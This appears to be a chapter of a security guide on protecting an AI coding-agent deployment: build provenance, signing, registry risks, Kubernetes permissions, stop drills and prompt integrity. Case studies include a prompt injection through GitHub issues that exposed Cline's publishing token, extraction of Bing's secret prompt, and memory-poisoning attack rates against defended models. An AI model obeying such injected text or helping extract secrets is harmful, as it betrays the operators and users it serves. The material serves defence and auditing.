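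A lock file lists each package's version and hash. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, points out that the common command `pip freeze` lists versions without hashes, so its output isn't a lock file.

### Building the image and recording its provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how well a build resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels.

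| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| L2 | A hosted build service writes and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the key that signs provenance away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

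An attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, showed in May 2026 why the difference between L2 and L3 matters. Attackers published malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, all with valid provenance that named the right repository and release job. The attackers' code had in fact run inside that job (SLSA, 2026). It entered through a build cache that the job shared with a less trusted job, then took the release job's identity token and published the packages.

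Several reports described the provenance as L3, but the SLSA project says that npm, the JavaScript registry, provides only L2. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but its argument is convincing because L3 explicitly forbids one build from planting files in another's cache. Checking for the expected repository and job would not have helped, since both were correct. A better clue was that the two release runs had failed but still published packages. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, not from its own alerts, according to InfoQ (2026).

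The example company has an extra reason to isolate its release job. When the agent opens a pull request, the pipeline tests the code before a human reviews it, and a hostile issue may have influenced that code. The test job must therefore share no cache or credentials with the release job.

### Why a signing key needs more than secrecy

To sign an image, a program combines the image's digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The private key must stay secret, but an intruder can misuse it without seeing it. If the company keeps the key in hardware that prevents copying but lets every build job request signatures, an intruder in any of those jobs could sign a malicious image.

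The company therefore also has to restrict who can use the key and record every use in a log the user can't erase. Without that record, a company that discovers an intruder can't tell which signatures to distrust.

On 31 March 2026, a job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Attackers had taken over a lead maintainer's npm account, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The job had access to the certificate that identifies apps such as ChatGPT Desktop and Codex as OpenAI's.

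The asset at risk was that signing certificate. Only reviewed code should have been able to run where the certificate was available, and this objective was not met. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the failure to two settings. The job referred to an outside component by a movable tag instead of a fixed commit hash, and it set no minimum age for new packages. CPO Magazine reports that the malicious versions were available for three hours, so even a one-day minimum would have kept them out.

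OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the job loaded the certificate. It found no malware signed in OpenAI's name, but replaced the certificate anyway. Revoking the old certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time, so OpenAI blocked Apple's approval of new software under that certificate and gave users until 8 May to update.

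The malware from the TanStack attack then reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) says that source repositories the two employees could access contained signing certificates for the company's products. This time OpenAI missed the objective of keeping signing material out of places that ordinary staff accounts can read. It had begun introducing a minimum package age after the Axios incident, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

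### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Sigstore, an open-source project, removes the need to store a signing key for years. Sigstore's *Overview* describes a process that would work like this for the example's release job:

1. The job creates a new key pair in memory.
2. It sends the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, with an identity token from the build service that names the repository and the job.
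3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for 10 minutes.
4. The job signs the image's digest and discards the private key.
5. The job adds the digest, signature and certificate to a public log, which nobody can edit afterwards.

Later, the cluster checks that the signature matches the image, that the certificate comes from Sigstore, and that the log contains the entry. The log's timestamp shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid. The cluster must also check that the certificate identifies the release job, because anyone with an email address can get a Sigstore certificate in their own name.

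The company has been signing releases with one long-lived key and is now switching to Sigstore. Sigstore's public log will show the repository's name and the time of each release, which the company accepts. A company that doesn't want to publish these details can run its own copy of Sigstore.

With the new system, an attacker needs the release job's identity token instead of a key, and the TanStack attackers took that token. Sigstore can also accept SPIFFE identities. A company that signs with them has to protect its SPIFFE trust root as carefully as a signing key, because anyone who controls the root can sign a release.

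Sigstore's *Security model* warns that Sigstore doesn't monitor the log for its users. If a thief signs something as the company, the log will contain the evidence, but the company has to look for it.

Until the company removes the old key from the cluster's list of trusted signers, someone with a forgotten copy could sign an image that the cluster accepts, and the signature might not appear in any public log.

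### Checking the image before it starts

Kubernetes can require approval from a separate program, called an admission webhook, before each container starts. The company's webhook checks the container image's signature and looks up its digest in the list of approved images.

The list is necessary because a signature stays valid after the company discovers a flaw. Version 2.3 may have a serious bug, but its signature is still valid because the release job did sign it. The signature also stays valid after the certificate expires, since the cluster checks only whether the certificate was valid when the job signed. To withdraw version 2.3, the company removes its digest from the list and stops any containers already running it.

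The company sets Kubernetes to block images from starting when the webhook is down, because otherwise an attacker who can crash the webhook could start any image. As a result, an outage can also prevent other programs on the cluster from starting.

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled the signing identity signed those exact bytes. The source code could still be malicious, for example because a reviewer approved a harmful pull request. SLSA's separate source track records who reviewed a change and which rules applied to the repository at the time. The company could also require that record, but it would show only that a review took place, and the reviewer may have missed something.

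The packages inside the image, which its software bill of materials lists, could also have been malicious before the build began.

If an independent machine builds the same source and gets the same digest, it is much less likely that someone tampered with the original build pipeline. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 percent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass this test. The test doesn't detect a poisoned package that both builds fetch, because the resulting images will still match.

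### Signing model files

The example company's provider runs the model, so the company has no model file to check. A company that runs its own model should treat the file like any other software it downloads.

A model usually comes as several files, including its weights, its settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list, so replacing the tokenizer invalidates the signature even if the weights are unchanged. The signer can use Sigstore or an ordinary key.

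NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalog this way. Its software for running models compares each download with an expected checksum automatically, but users have to check the signature separately, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The checksum detects a damaged download but offers little protection against an attacker who can replace both the file and the expected checksum.

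*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking signatures when a cluster downloads a model is still manual. One available webhook automates the check, but only for programs with a particular label, so someone has to make sure that every program that loads a model has it.

A larger gap appears when people run a quantized model, a copy that stores each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. Often a third party makes the copy, and the original publisher's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but its signature shows only who made the copy, not that it came from the signed original.

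Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer copies of models in GGUF, a popular format. Two had no model file. None of the other 198 included enough information for an outsider to repeat the publisher's process and expect the same bytes. The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with more documentation than most. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven exactly on ordinary PC processors. The copies are therefore not necessarily suspicious, but users can seldom check them. A company could avoid the problem by making its own copy from a signed original and signing the result.

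### Registries, publishers and names

Agents use software and instructions from several kinds of registry, which need different checks.

| Registry | What the company gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | A packaged program | A tag can move to another image |
| Packages | Library code, which may run during installation | A build without a lock file may take a new version automatically |
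| Models | Weights and settings, sometimes with code | Some formats can run code when a program loads them |
| MCP servers | A program, or the address of a remote service | The operator of a remote service can change it without a new download |
| Agent skills | Instructions and scripts | The harm may be in ordinary text that the agent follows |

A company can use a digest to pin a downloaded MCP server or skill to one version. This doesn't work for a remote server, whose behavior can change at any time, so the company has to rely on limiting the server's permissions and watching for changes in its tool descriptions.

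Published measurements of malicious entries cover different things. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day and says that most of its malware arrives as new packages, often with names similar to those of popular ones. Chen and colleagues confirmed that about 0.5 percent of the skills in their sample were malicious, but they looked only for leaked credentials, so the total share of malicious skills is probably higher.

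Few model registries seem to check what people upload. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several and found active, documented scanning only at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's "Safe" label means only that its scanners found nothing. PyTorch Hub ran Python code from model repositories with no protections of its own.

Each entry also depends on its publisher's account. The publisher can store a long-lived publishing token or use trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts short-lived tokens from one named build job. Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, but an intruder in that job may be able to publish every package tied to the job's repository.

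Package names also need owners. Suppose the company has an internal library called "date-tools" and its build looks for packages in both the company registry and PyPI. If an outsider registers "date-tools" on PyPI, the build may fetch the outsider's version. The company should specify which registry supplies each name. Abandoned packages carry a similar risk, since someone might register the publisher's expired email domain and use it to take over the publisher's account.

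Many companies fetch packages through a caching proxy, which keeps a copy of everything it downloads. Builds can then continue during a registry outage, but the proxy may keep supplying a malicious version after the registry has removed it. These companies need a way to delete a version from the cache quickly. They should also restrict which programs can contact the proxy, since agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident got out through a package service.

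### Cline's publishing token

Cline makes a coding agent and distributes its command-line version through npm. In December 2025 it added a separate agent that read every new issue on its GitHub page and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could try to inject instructions into this second agent by filing an issue.

That agent's job had no permission to change the source code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had access to publishing tokens. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that the tokens for nightly test releases gave the same access as those for production releases. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published it on 9 February.

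*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that Cline then began replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page, but the exposed token still worked and wasn't listed there. On 17 February someone used it to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent software, on users' machines. The version was available for about eight hours.

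Rizwan says the release contained no malicious code. He explains how the flaw exposed the token but not how this person obtained it. The Hacker News (2026) reported it was unclear who was responsible. The asset was the npm publishing token, and Cline missed two objectives: only the release job should have been able to publish, and a revoked token should have stopped working. Trying the old token after the replacement would have exposed the mistake. Cline now tests the credential itself and has moved to trusted publishing.

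### The LiteLLM packages

Agent frameworks and MCP servers often include LiteLLM, open-source software that forwards requests to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI that collected passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens from the machines they ran on.

The company's founders trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that their build pipeline used without pinning its version (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). All pipeline steps shared one environment that contained long-lived publishing credentials, so a compromised scanner could read them. The asset was the PyPI publishing token, and the unmet objective was that only the publishing step should be able to read it.

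The source code was clean, so reviewing it would not have exposed the attack. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. Users of the official container image were unaffected because its build used fixed package versions.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured two hours and 32 minutes from the first upload to the quarantine, and counted more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration seems more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute for the malicious versions alone, and LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 a minute across all versions. At that normal rate, there would be about 258,000 downloads in 152 minutes, and the malicious versions would be roughly 46 percent of them. PyPI concludes that 40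 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was newest.

A lock file with hashes would have protected those users unless they updated it during the attack. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, where a build ignores versions released in, for example, the last three days. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the malicious Axios, Cline and LiteLLM releases. A cooldown doesn't help against malware that takes longer to discover, and it delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

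### Auditing signing, building and publishing

The auditor first lists every person, job and token that can sign an image or publish to a registry the company uses, including registry administrators, nightly jobs and old tokens. The auditor then tries a harmless request with each token the company believes it has revoked, because Cline's experience shows that a management page can be incomplete.

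The auditor next picks a recent release and checks that its provenance matches the expected repository, branch and job, and that the run finished successfully. Rebuilding the release on a separate machine gives stronger evidence. Two builds of the same container image can have different digests just because each contains its build time, so if the digests don't match, the auditor compares the files inside. Cline and LiteLLM both compared their earlier releases with the source code in this way after their incidents.

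Kubernetes reports the digest of every running container, and the auditor compares these digests with the approved list. Suppose 38 of the 40 runs use version 2.8 and two use version 2.7. If operators switched versions an hour ago and a run can last two hours, the two older runs probably started before the switch. But the auditor needs to investigate any digest that was never on the list, even if the image is tagged "2.8".

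The auditor then offers different images to a test cluster.

| Image | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Approved image that the release job signed | Starts |
| Unsigned image | Refused |
| Image that a developer signed with their own Sigstore identity | Refused |
| Image signed with the company's old key | Refused |
| Earlier release that is no longer on the approved list | Refused |
| Approved image specified by tag instead of digest | Refused |
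| Unsigned image while the webhook is stopped | Refused |

For the tests of the signer, the auditor should add the image's digest to the test cluster's approved list. Otherwise the cluster might refuse the image only because its digest is not on the list, and the auditor would not learn whether the signature check works.

Finally, the auditor searches the public log for the release job's identity. Every signature should match an approved release. If the log contains 13 signatures for 12 releases, someone has to explain the extra one, which could come from a repeated job or a stolen token. To test the alert, the auditor signs a harmless file outside a release and times how long the security team takes to notice. Searching the log can't detect a poisoned build within a planned release, because the company would expect that release's signature.

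### The register rows

The old signing key stays in the register until the company has destroyed every copy and confirmed that the cluster no longer accepts it.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file | Source repository | Build engineer | Builds use only packages whose hashes it lists; changes need two engineers' approval; new packages wait three days unless they fix a security flaw | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Offer a changed package and a one-day-old version to a test build | 15 January 2027 |
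| Package proxy | Company cluster | Head of platform engineering | Only build jobs can use it; it stops supplying a withdrawn version within one hour | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Rev HIGH | Contact it from an agent run; withdraw a test package and time the last download | 15 January 2027 |
| Release job | Build pipeline | Build engineer | It runs only approved code; no other job can change its cache or read its credentials | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW | Plant a harmless marked file in the test job's cache and look for it in a release build | 15 January 2027 |
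| Release job's signing identity | Build service | Head of security operations | Only the release job can sign with it; a signature without an approved release raises an alert within 15 minutes | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Auth HIGH, Acc HIGH | Request a signature from another job; sign a harmless file outside a release and time the alert | 15 January 2027 |
| Old signing key | Key store, plus backups | Head of security operations | No cluster accepts it; nobody can sign with it; staff destroy every copy by 31 October 2026 | C HIGH, I LOW, A LOW, Rev HIGH | Sign a test image with it before destruction and offer the image to a test cluster | 2 November 2026 |
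| Agent's container image and provenance | Company registry | Build engineer | Nobody can change them after publication; the provenance names the approved source and the release job | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Try to replace a test image; rebuild one release and compare | 15 January 2027 |
| Company registry | Company cluster, plus backups | Head of platform engineering | Only release jobs can add images; nobody can move a tag; downloads resume within one hour of an outage | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Upload an image and move a tag as a developer; time a recovery | 15 January 2027 |
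| Admission webhook and its lists | Company cluster | Head of platform engineering | Changes need two engineers' approval; no image starts without a valid signature and an approved digest; a withdrawn image can't start after 10 minutes | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Rev HIGH | Offer the images in the table above; withdraw one and time the last successful start | 15 January 2027 |

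## Management planes

The admission webhook refuses unsigned images, but an administrator who can edit the cluster's settings can switch the webhook off. The management plane is the set of interfaces through which operators create, configure, update and stop the deployment. The example company has eight such interfaces.

| Interface | What it controls | A protection it can defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API | Which programs run, and under which accounts | The check on images |
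| Cloud console | The cluster's machines, disks and backups | Kubernetes permissions, since someone could copy a disk and read it elsewhere |
| Administration API of the service that starts runs | Which events start a run, and how many runs can be in progress | The rule that an engineer must assign each issue |
| Gateway settings | Which programs can connect, and which policy applies | The tool policy |
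| Model routing | Which provider and model receive the prompts | The limits on who sees private source code |
| Pipeline settings | Which build jobs run, and with which credentials | The isolation of the release job |
| Vault administration | Which programs can read which secrets | The separation between the harness and the repository token |
| Suppliers' support access | The company's data and settings on suppliers' systems | The company's own login rules |

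Most protections compare a request with a setting, so anyone who can change the setting can decide the result. If someone changes the address to which the gateway sends model requests, every prompt goes to a server of their choice, and that server's replies determine the agent's tool calls. The gateway still checks each call, but a harmful pull request can pass those checks.

The rule that protects the main branch would survive this, because it is in the repository, which has a different administrator. For its most important objectives, the company should keep at least one protection in a system that the cluster's administrators don't control.

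### Restricting changes while keeping a way to stop

The company sets two objectives for the management plane:

*Only authorized people and processes can change the deployment, and each change needs two engineers' approval.*

*One on-call engineer can stop every run within five minutes, even if the company's sign-in service or the Kubernetes API is down.*

These conflict because an emergency account that works without the sign-in service also bypasses that service's checks. Anyone who steals the account could use it when the company is least able to notice.

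The company reduces the conflict by letting one engineer stop the agent but requiring two to change or restart it. A careless or malicious engineer could therefore halt the agent, which the company accepts because the agent's availability is graded LOW. Repairs sometimes need wider access, so there is a separate emergency repair account that two people must open together.

Stopping the agent also takes more than one action. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Podala Narasimha proposes a single rehearsed "kill switch" that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its containers, cuts off its network and ends its gateway sessions. He argues that revoking the identity alone is enough if every action passes through the gateway. In the example, that holds only if the gateway checks for revocation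 at every call.

If the Kubernetes API fails, running containers usually continue, but operators can't use the API to remove them. The company therefore needs a way to stop the agent from outside the cluster. An engineer can prevent the model from choosing further actions by disabling the API key in the model provider's console, and can suspend the tool server's access in the repository's settings.

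### Permissions that lead to control of a cluster

In Kubernetes, a role lists verbs, such as `get` or `create`, and the kinds of object they apply to. A binding gives the role to a person or service account, often only within one namespace (a named part of the cluster). Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes several permissions that let their holder gain more access than the role seems to give.

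| Permission in the role | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| `get`, `list` or `watch` on `secrets` | Read the secrets' contents; `list` returns more than their names |
| `create` on `pods`, `deployments` or `jobs` | Run a program under any service account in the namespace and attach the namespace's secrets |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issue tokens for existing service accounts |
| `escalate` or `bind` on roles | Grant permissions that the holder lacks |
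| `impersonate` on users, groups or service accounts | Act with their permissions |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Run commands in every pod on a machine, without audit logging or admission checks |
| `create` on `certificatesigningrequests`, with `update` on their approval | Issue a login certificate in any name, including that of a system component |
| Write access to webhook configurations | Read objects as they enter the cluster and, with some webhooks, alter them |
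| `create` on `persistentvolumes` | Reach the files of the underlying machine |
| `patch` on `namespaces` | Change labels so that looser security rules apply |

The service that starts agent runs needs permission to create pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. If the runs and the tool servers shared a namespace, anyone who took over that service could start a program under the repository tool server's account. The admission webhook would only partly prevent this, because it checks which image starts but not which account the program uses. The company therefore puts the runs in their own namespace, which contains no secrets or powerful accounts.

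The auditor should also look for roles that contain `*`, which covers every kind of object, including kinds added to the cluster later. Bindings for deleted users are dangerous too, because anyone who can create a user with the same name inherits the old permissions. Members of the group `system:masters` bypass all permission checks, and removing their bindings doesn't end their access, so a stolen emergency account in that group would be hard to revoke.

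### Agents that administer their own cluster

The code-maintenance agent can only read the cluster's metrics. If the company added a second agent to restart failing programs, Podala Narasimha would deny that agent permission to read secrets, run commands inside containers, issue tokens or edit roles. The agent would have no network route to the Kubernetes API and would act through a tool server instead, and admission rules would reject changes to the agents' own namespace. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want companies to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

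The main reason to put this agent on a separate cluster is that it would otherwise administer its own gateway, its logs and the controls for stopping it. Even without an attacker, it could shut down the gateway while trying to free memory. A separate cluster also lets the agent keep working when the production cluster fails, which is when the company most needs repairs.

But a second cluster needs its own patches and administrators, and its credentials for the production cluster would be valuable to an attacker. Podala Narasimha's framework allows both arrangements and includes no measurements favoring either. A second cluster is probably worth the extra work once an agent can change running programs without approval. For an agent that only reads metrics, a separate namespace should be enough.

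### Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Its server runs the resulting "flows", which often contain API keys, so whoever controls the server usually controls the agents and their secrets. Attackers have exploited several flaws in Langflow.

| Flaw | Login needed | Fixed in version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | No | 1.3.0 | Listed as exploited on 5 May 2025 |
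| CVE-2026-33017 | No | 1.9.0 | Attacks within 20 hours of the advisory of 17 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Yes | 1.9.2 | Attacks from 25 June 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | No | 1.7.1 | Attempts from 19 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | No | 1.13.0 | Announced on 28 October 2026 |

The first date comes from Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), which reproduces the entry in the catalog of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

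In the March 2026 Langflow case, the vulnerable interface needed no login because it ran flows that their owners had made public. But it also accepted a replacement flow from the caller, and that flow could contain code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), the researcher who reported the flaw said that requiring a login would have broken public flows, and that the fix was to stop accepting replacements. The asset was the flow-building interface, and Langflow did not meet the objective that only authorized users can supply code for the server to run.

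Sysdig, the security firm that observed the attacks, said no exploit code was public at the time and attackers worked from the advisory. CISA gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix the flaw, so an agency that waited until the deadline would have been open to attack for about three weeks. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* relays Sysdig's advice not to expose Langflow directly to the internet. That advice is sound because few companies can install every update within 20 hours.

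The June flaw let any user run another user's flow with that user's credentials. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) explains that this gave attackers nothing beyond what the March flaw already gave them on a server that one company runs for itself. On a service shared by many customers, the June flaw could expose one customer's secrets to another.

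Updating the software isn't always enough. CVE-2026-33497 can expose the key that signs Langflow's login tokens, so CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) recommends replacing the key after the update. Otherwise, someone who copied the old key might still be able to forge a login.

IBM, which makes Langflow, made the October announcement and offered no workaround for people who couldn't update. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, describes a third flaw disclosed in that announcement. A user with few permissions could get Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code containing operating system commands, which made the assistant a confused deputy inside the management interface.

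Attackers still exploit old flaws. In *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, Cashdollar (2026) reports attacks through the 2025 flaw 14 months after CISA listed it. He notes that teams often put experimental tools on production networks without isolating them.

### Smithery

In June 2025, GitGuardian found a Smithery token on a build server, which needed it to upload container images. Smithery's cloud provider used the same type of token for its image registry and for controlling machines, and this token had permission for both. GitGuardian showed that the token let it run commands on a hosted MCP server, and it saw an API key in one server's traffic.

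The asset was the management interface of Smithery's cloud account. The objective was to prevent anyone from using an image-upload credential to control running servers, and Smithery's setup did not meet it. GitGuardian reported the problem on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

### What the exposure counts measure

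CrowdSec and GitGuardian both published counts, as did Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a study of the source code of MCP servers.

| Count | How the researchers made it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 275 internet addresses (CrowdSec) | Counted addresses that sent requests matching CVE-2026-33497 between 19 and 31 August 2026 | How many Langflow servers were vulnerable, or how many attackers there were, since one attacker can use many addresses |
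| 3,243 applications (GitGuardian) | Read the total from one reply by the cloud provider's management interface | How many customers had secrets there; some applications were part of Smithery's own service |
| 600 to 1,650 code repositories (Trend Micro) | Estimated the number with exploitable flaws among more than 19,000 MCP server repositories | How many running servers use that code |

Trend Micro also found that only 4.1 percent of the flaws its AI tools identified were exploitable. An unverified list from such a tool would therefore greatly overstate the number of exploitable flaws.

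None of these figures measures how many agent or tool servers anyone can use without a login. Researchers could count them by scanning the internet for servers that carry out requests without requiring credentials. The count would include decoys and public demonstrations, and it would miss servers reachable only from inside a company's network. A company can get a more useful answer by scanning its own systems.

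### Auditing the management plane

#### Finding the interfaces

The auditor looks for management interfaces from several places, then tries to log in to each one with an ordinary account and with the agent's credentials.

| Starting point | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Outside connection | Only the cloud console and suppliers' login pages answer, and the login fails |
| Ordinary staff laptop | Login pages may answer, but the login fails |
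| Test run of the agent | No management interface answers |
| Administrator's laptop, with an administrator's account | Login works |

The deployment fails if the test run reaches even a login page, because most of the Langflow flaws needed no login. The administrator's login shows that the interfaces were working during the test. The scans should cover all the company's addresses, since a forgotten test server won't be on the list of eight interfaces.

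#### Reviewing the administrators

For each interface, the auditor exports a list of the accounts that can make changes and asks the owner why each one needs that access. The review should include service accounts, emergency accounts and the accounts of people who have left. Someone should also log in with each emergency account to confirm that it works and that its use raises an alert.

Suppliers' support staff are harder to check because the company can't see the supplier's list of administrators. The company can ask whether support staff need its approval before they enter its account, then compare the supplier's session records with those approvals. This only works if the supplier's records are complete.

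#### Comparing live and approved settings

The auditor exports the live roles, webhook settings, gateway settings and model routes, and compares them with the approved versions. If the approved settings include 12 administrator bindings and the cluster has 14, somebody has to explain both extra bindings, even if one may be left over from an emergency repair.

The comparison can't detect a change that someone made and reversed between two audits, so the auditor also needs the record of changes. That record won't include commands sent through `nodes/proxy`. If someone altered the approved version too, the comparison will find no difference, so the auditor should check who approved the latest changes to that version.

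#### Running a timed stop drill

If each of 40 runs makes four tool calls a minute, a stop that takes five minutes lets through up to 40 × 4 × 5 = 800 calls. The company uses a test copy to measure how long stopping really takes:

1. Start 40 harmless runs that keep writing to a test repository.
2. Turn off the test copy's sign-in service.
3. Ask an on-call engineer to stop the agent, and start the clock.
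4. Record the last model request, the last write that the repository accepts and the time when the last container ends.
5. Wait 15 minutes to see whether Kubernetes or the service that starts runs creates new ones.
6. Try to restart the agent with only one engineer's approval, which should fail.

The deployment misses its five-minute objective if the repository accepts another write after six minutes because the tool server still had requests waiting, even if the last container ended after two.

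The company then repeats the drill with the Kubernetes API blocked. The containers may keep running this time, so the result depends on the last model request and the last accepted write. OpenAI also recommends drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

A drill on a test copy doesn't show that the real emergency accounts work. Because the agent's availability is graded LOW, the company can also stop the real agent briefly every three months.

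### The register rows

The vault's row among the secrets already covers changes to its access rules.

| Asset | Location | Owner | Objective | Grade | Test | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API and roles | Company cluster | Head of platform engineering | Only listed administrators and service accounts can make changes; role changes need two engineers' approval; no agent run can connect | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Acc HIGH | Connect from a test run; try a role change with one approval; compare live and approved roles | 15 January 2027 |
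| Cloud console | Cloud provider | Head of platform engineering | Only named administrators can log in; copying a disk or deleting a backup needs two people's approval | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Acc HIGH | Log in as a developer; try to copy a test disk with one approval | 15 January 2027 |
| Administration API of the service that starts runs | Company cluster | Head of developer tools | One on-call engineer can pause it; changes and restarts need two engineers' approval | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Pause a test copy, then try to restart it with one approval | 15 January 2027 |
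| Gateway settings and model routing | Company cluster | Head of security operations | Prompts go only to approved providers; changes need two engineers' approval; alert within five minutes of any other change | C LOW, I HIGH, A MODERATE | Change a test route as an administrator and time the alert | 15 January 2027 |
| Pipeline settings | Build service | Build engineer | Only the build engineer and a second approver together can change jobs or their credentials | C LOW, I HIGH, A LOW | Try to give a test job the release job's credentials | 15 January 2027 |
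| Stop controls | Cluster, provider's console and repository settings | Head of security operations | One on-call engineer can stop every run within five minutes without the sign-in service or the Kubernetes API | C HIGH, I HIGH, A HIGH | Run both stop drills; stop the real agent every three months | 15 January 2027 |
| Emergency repair account | Two sealed hardware keys in separate safes | Head of security operations | Only two authorized people together can use it; every use raises an alert within five minutes; staff can revoke it within one hour | C HIGH, I HIGH, A MODERATE, Acc HIGH, Rev HIGH | Try it with one key; log in with both and time the alert; revoke a test account | 15 January 2027 |
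| Suppliers' support access | Suppliers' systems | Head of developer tools | Support staff enter only with the company's approval, for at most eight hours | C HIGH, I HIGH, A LOW, Acc HIGH | Compare 90 days of session records with approvals; try a test session after it expires | 15 January 2027 |

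## Prompts and stored instructions

Changing the gateway's settings requires administrator access, but someone without it may still be able to change what the agent does by editing text that the model reads as instructions. In the example deployment, this text comes from six places. The company only recently added two of them: skills, and a long-term memory where each run saves notes for later ones.

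| Text | Who can write it | Who reviews changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Release service, and cluster administrators by hand | Two engineers |
| Prompt templates | Harness developers | Code reviewers, who don't see the values that fill the gaps |
| Instruction files in repositories | Anyone whose pull request gets merged, including the agent | The repository's reviewers |
| Skills | Outside publishers and company developers | An engineer at installation, but perhaps nobody at updates |
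| Long-term memory | The agent | Nobody |
| Retrieved documents | Staff, customers and outside websites | Nobody, in the case of issues and websites |

A prompt template is text with gaps that the harness fills when a run starts, for example with the date. If the harness fills one of the gaps with the issue's title, any customer can add text to the system prompt.

Instruction files, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, tell coding agents how to build and test a project. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3 percent of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers edit these files often but rarely delete old instructions. An agent may also load a file that nobody has reviewed, because a contributor's branch checked out for testing can contain a different AGENTS.md. The company therefore has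 the harness load instruction files only from the main branch.

Skills are harder to review because the harm may come from text and scripts combined. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a test in which simpler scanners missed up to 89 percent of such malicious skills.

### Integrity before secrecy

The register lists the system prompt as HIGH for integrity but LOW for confidentiality, because a hostile edit would do more harm than a leak. Prompts are also hard to keep secret. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that people used prompt injection to extract Microsoft's instructions for its Bing chatbot, including one to keep the name "Sydney" secret. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts. The company should therefore write its prompts on the assumption that outsiders will read them. This is another reason for its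 rule against putting credentials in prompts.

Some companies have good reasons to keep their prompts secret. A consulting firm's prompt might contain its own valuation method, which a competitor could copy. A prompt can also reveal defences. If a refund agent is instructed to approve claims under $50 without a receipt, a fraudster who reads the prompt knows to keep claims below that amount.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on defences against text hidden in documents to make AI assistants save false memories about their users. With carefully optimized warnings in the system prompt, the attack worked on the model Kimi K2.6 in 6.2 percent of cases. This rose to 64.6 percent after the researchers adapted the attack with access to the defended prompt's format. Another defence combined simpler warnings with markers around outside text. On Kimi,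 it limited the original and adapted attacks to 3.4 and 3.0 percent, but on DeepSeek V4-Pro it failed against both.

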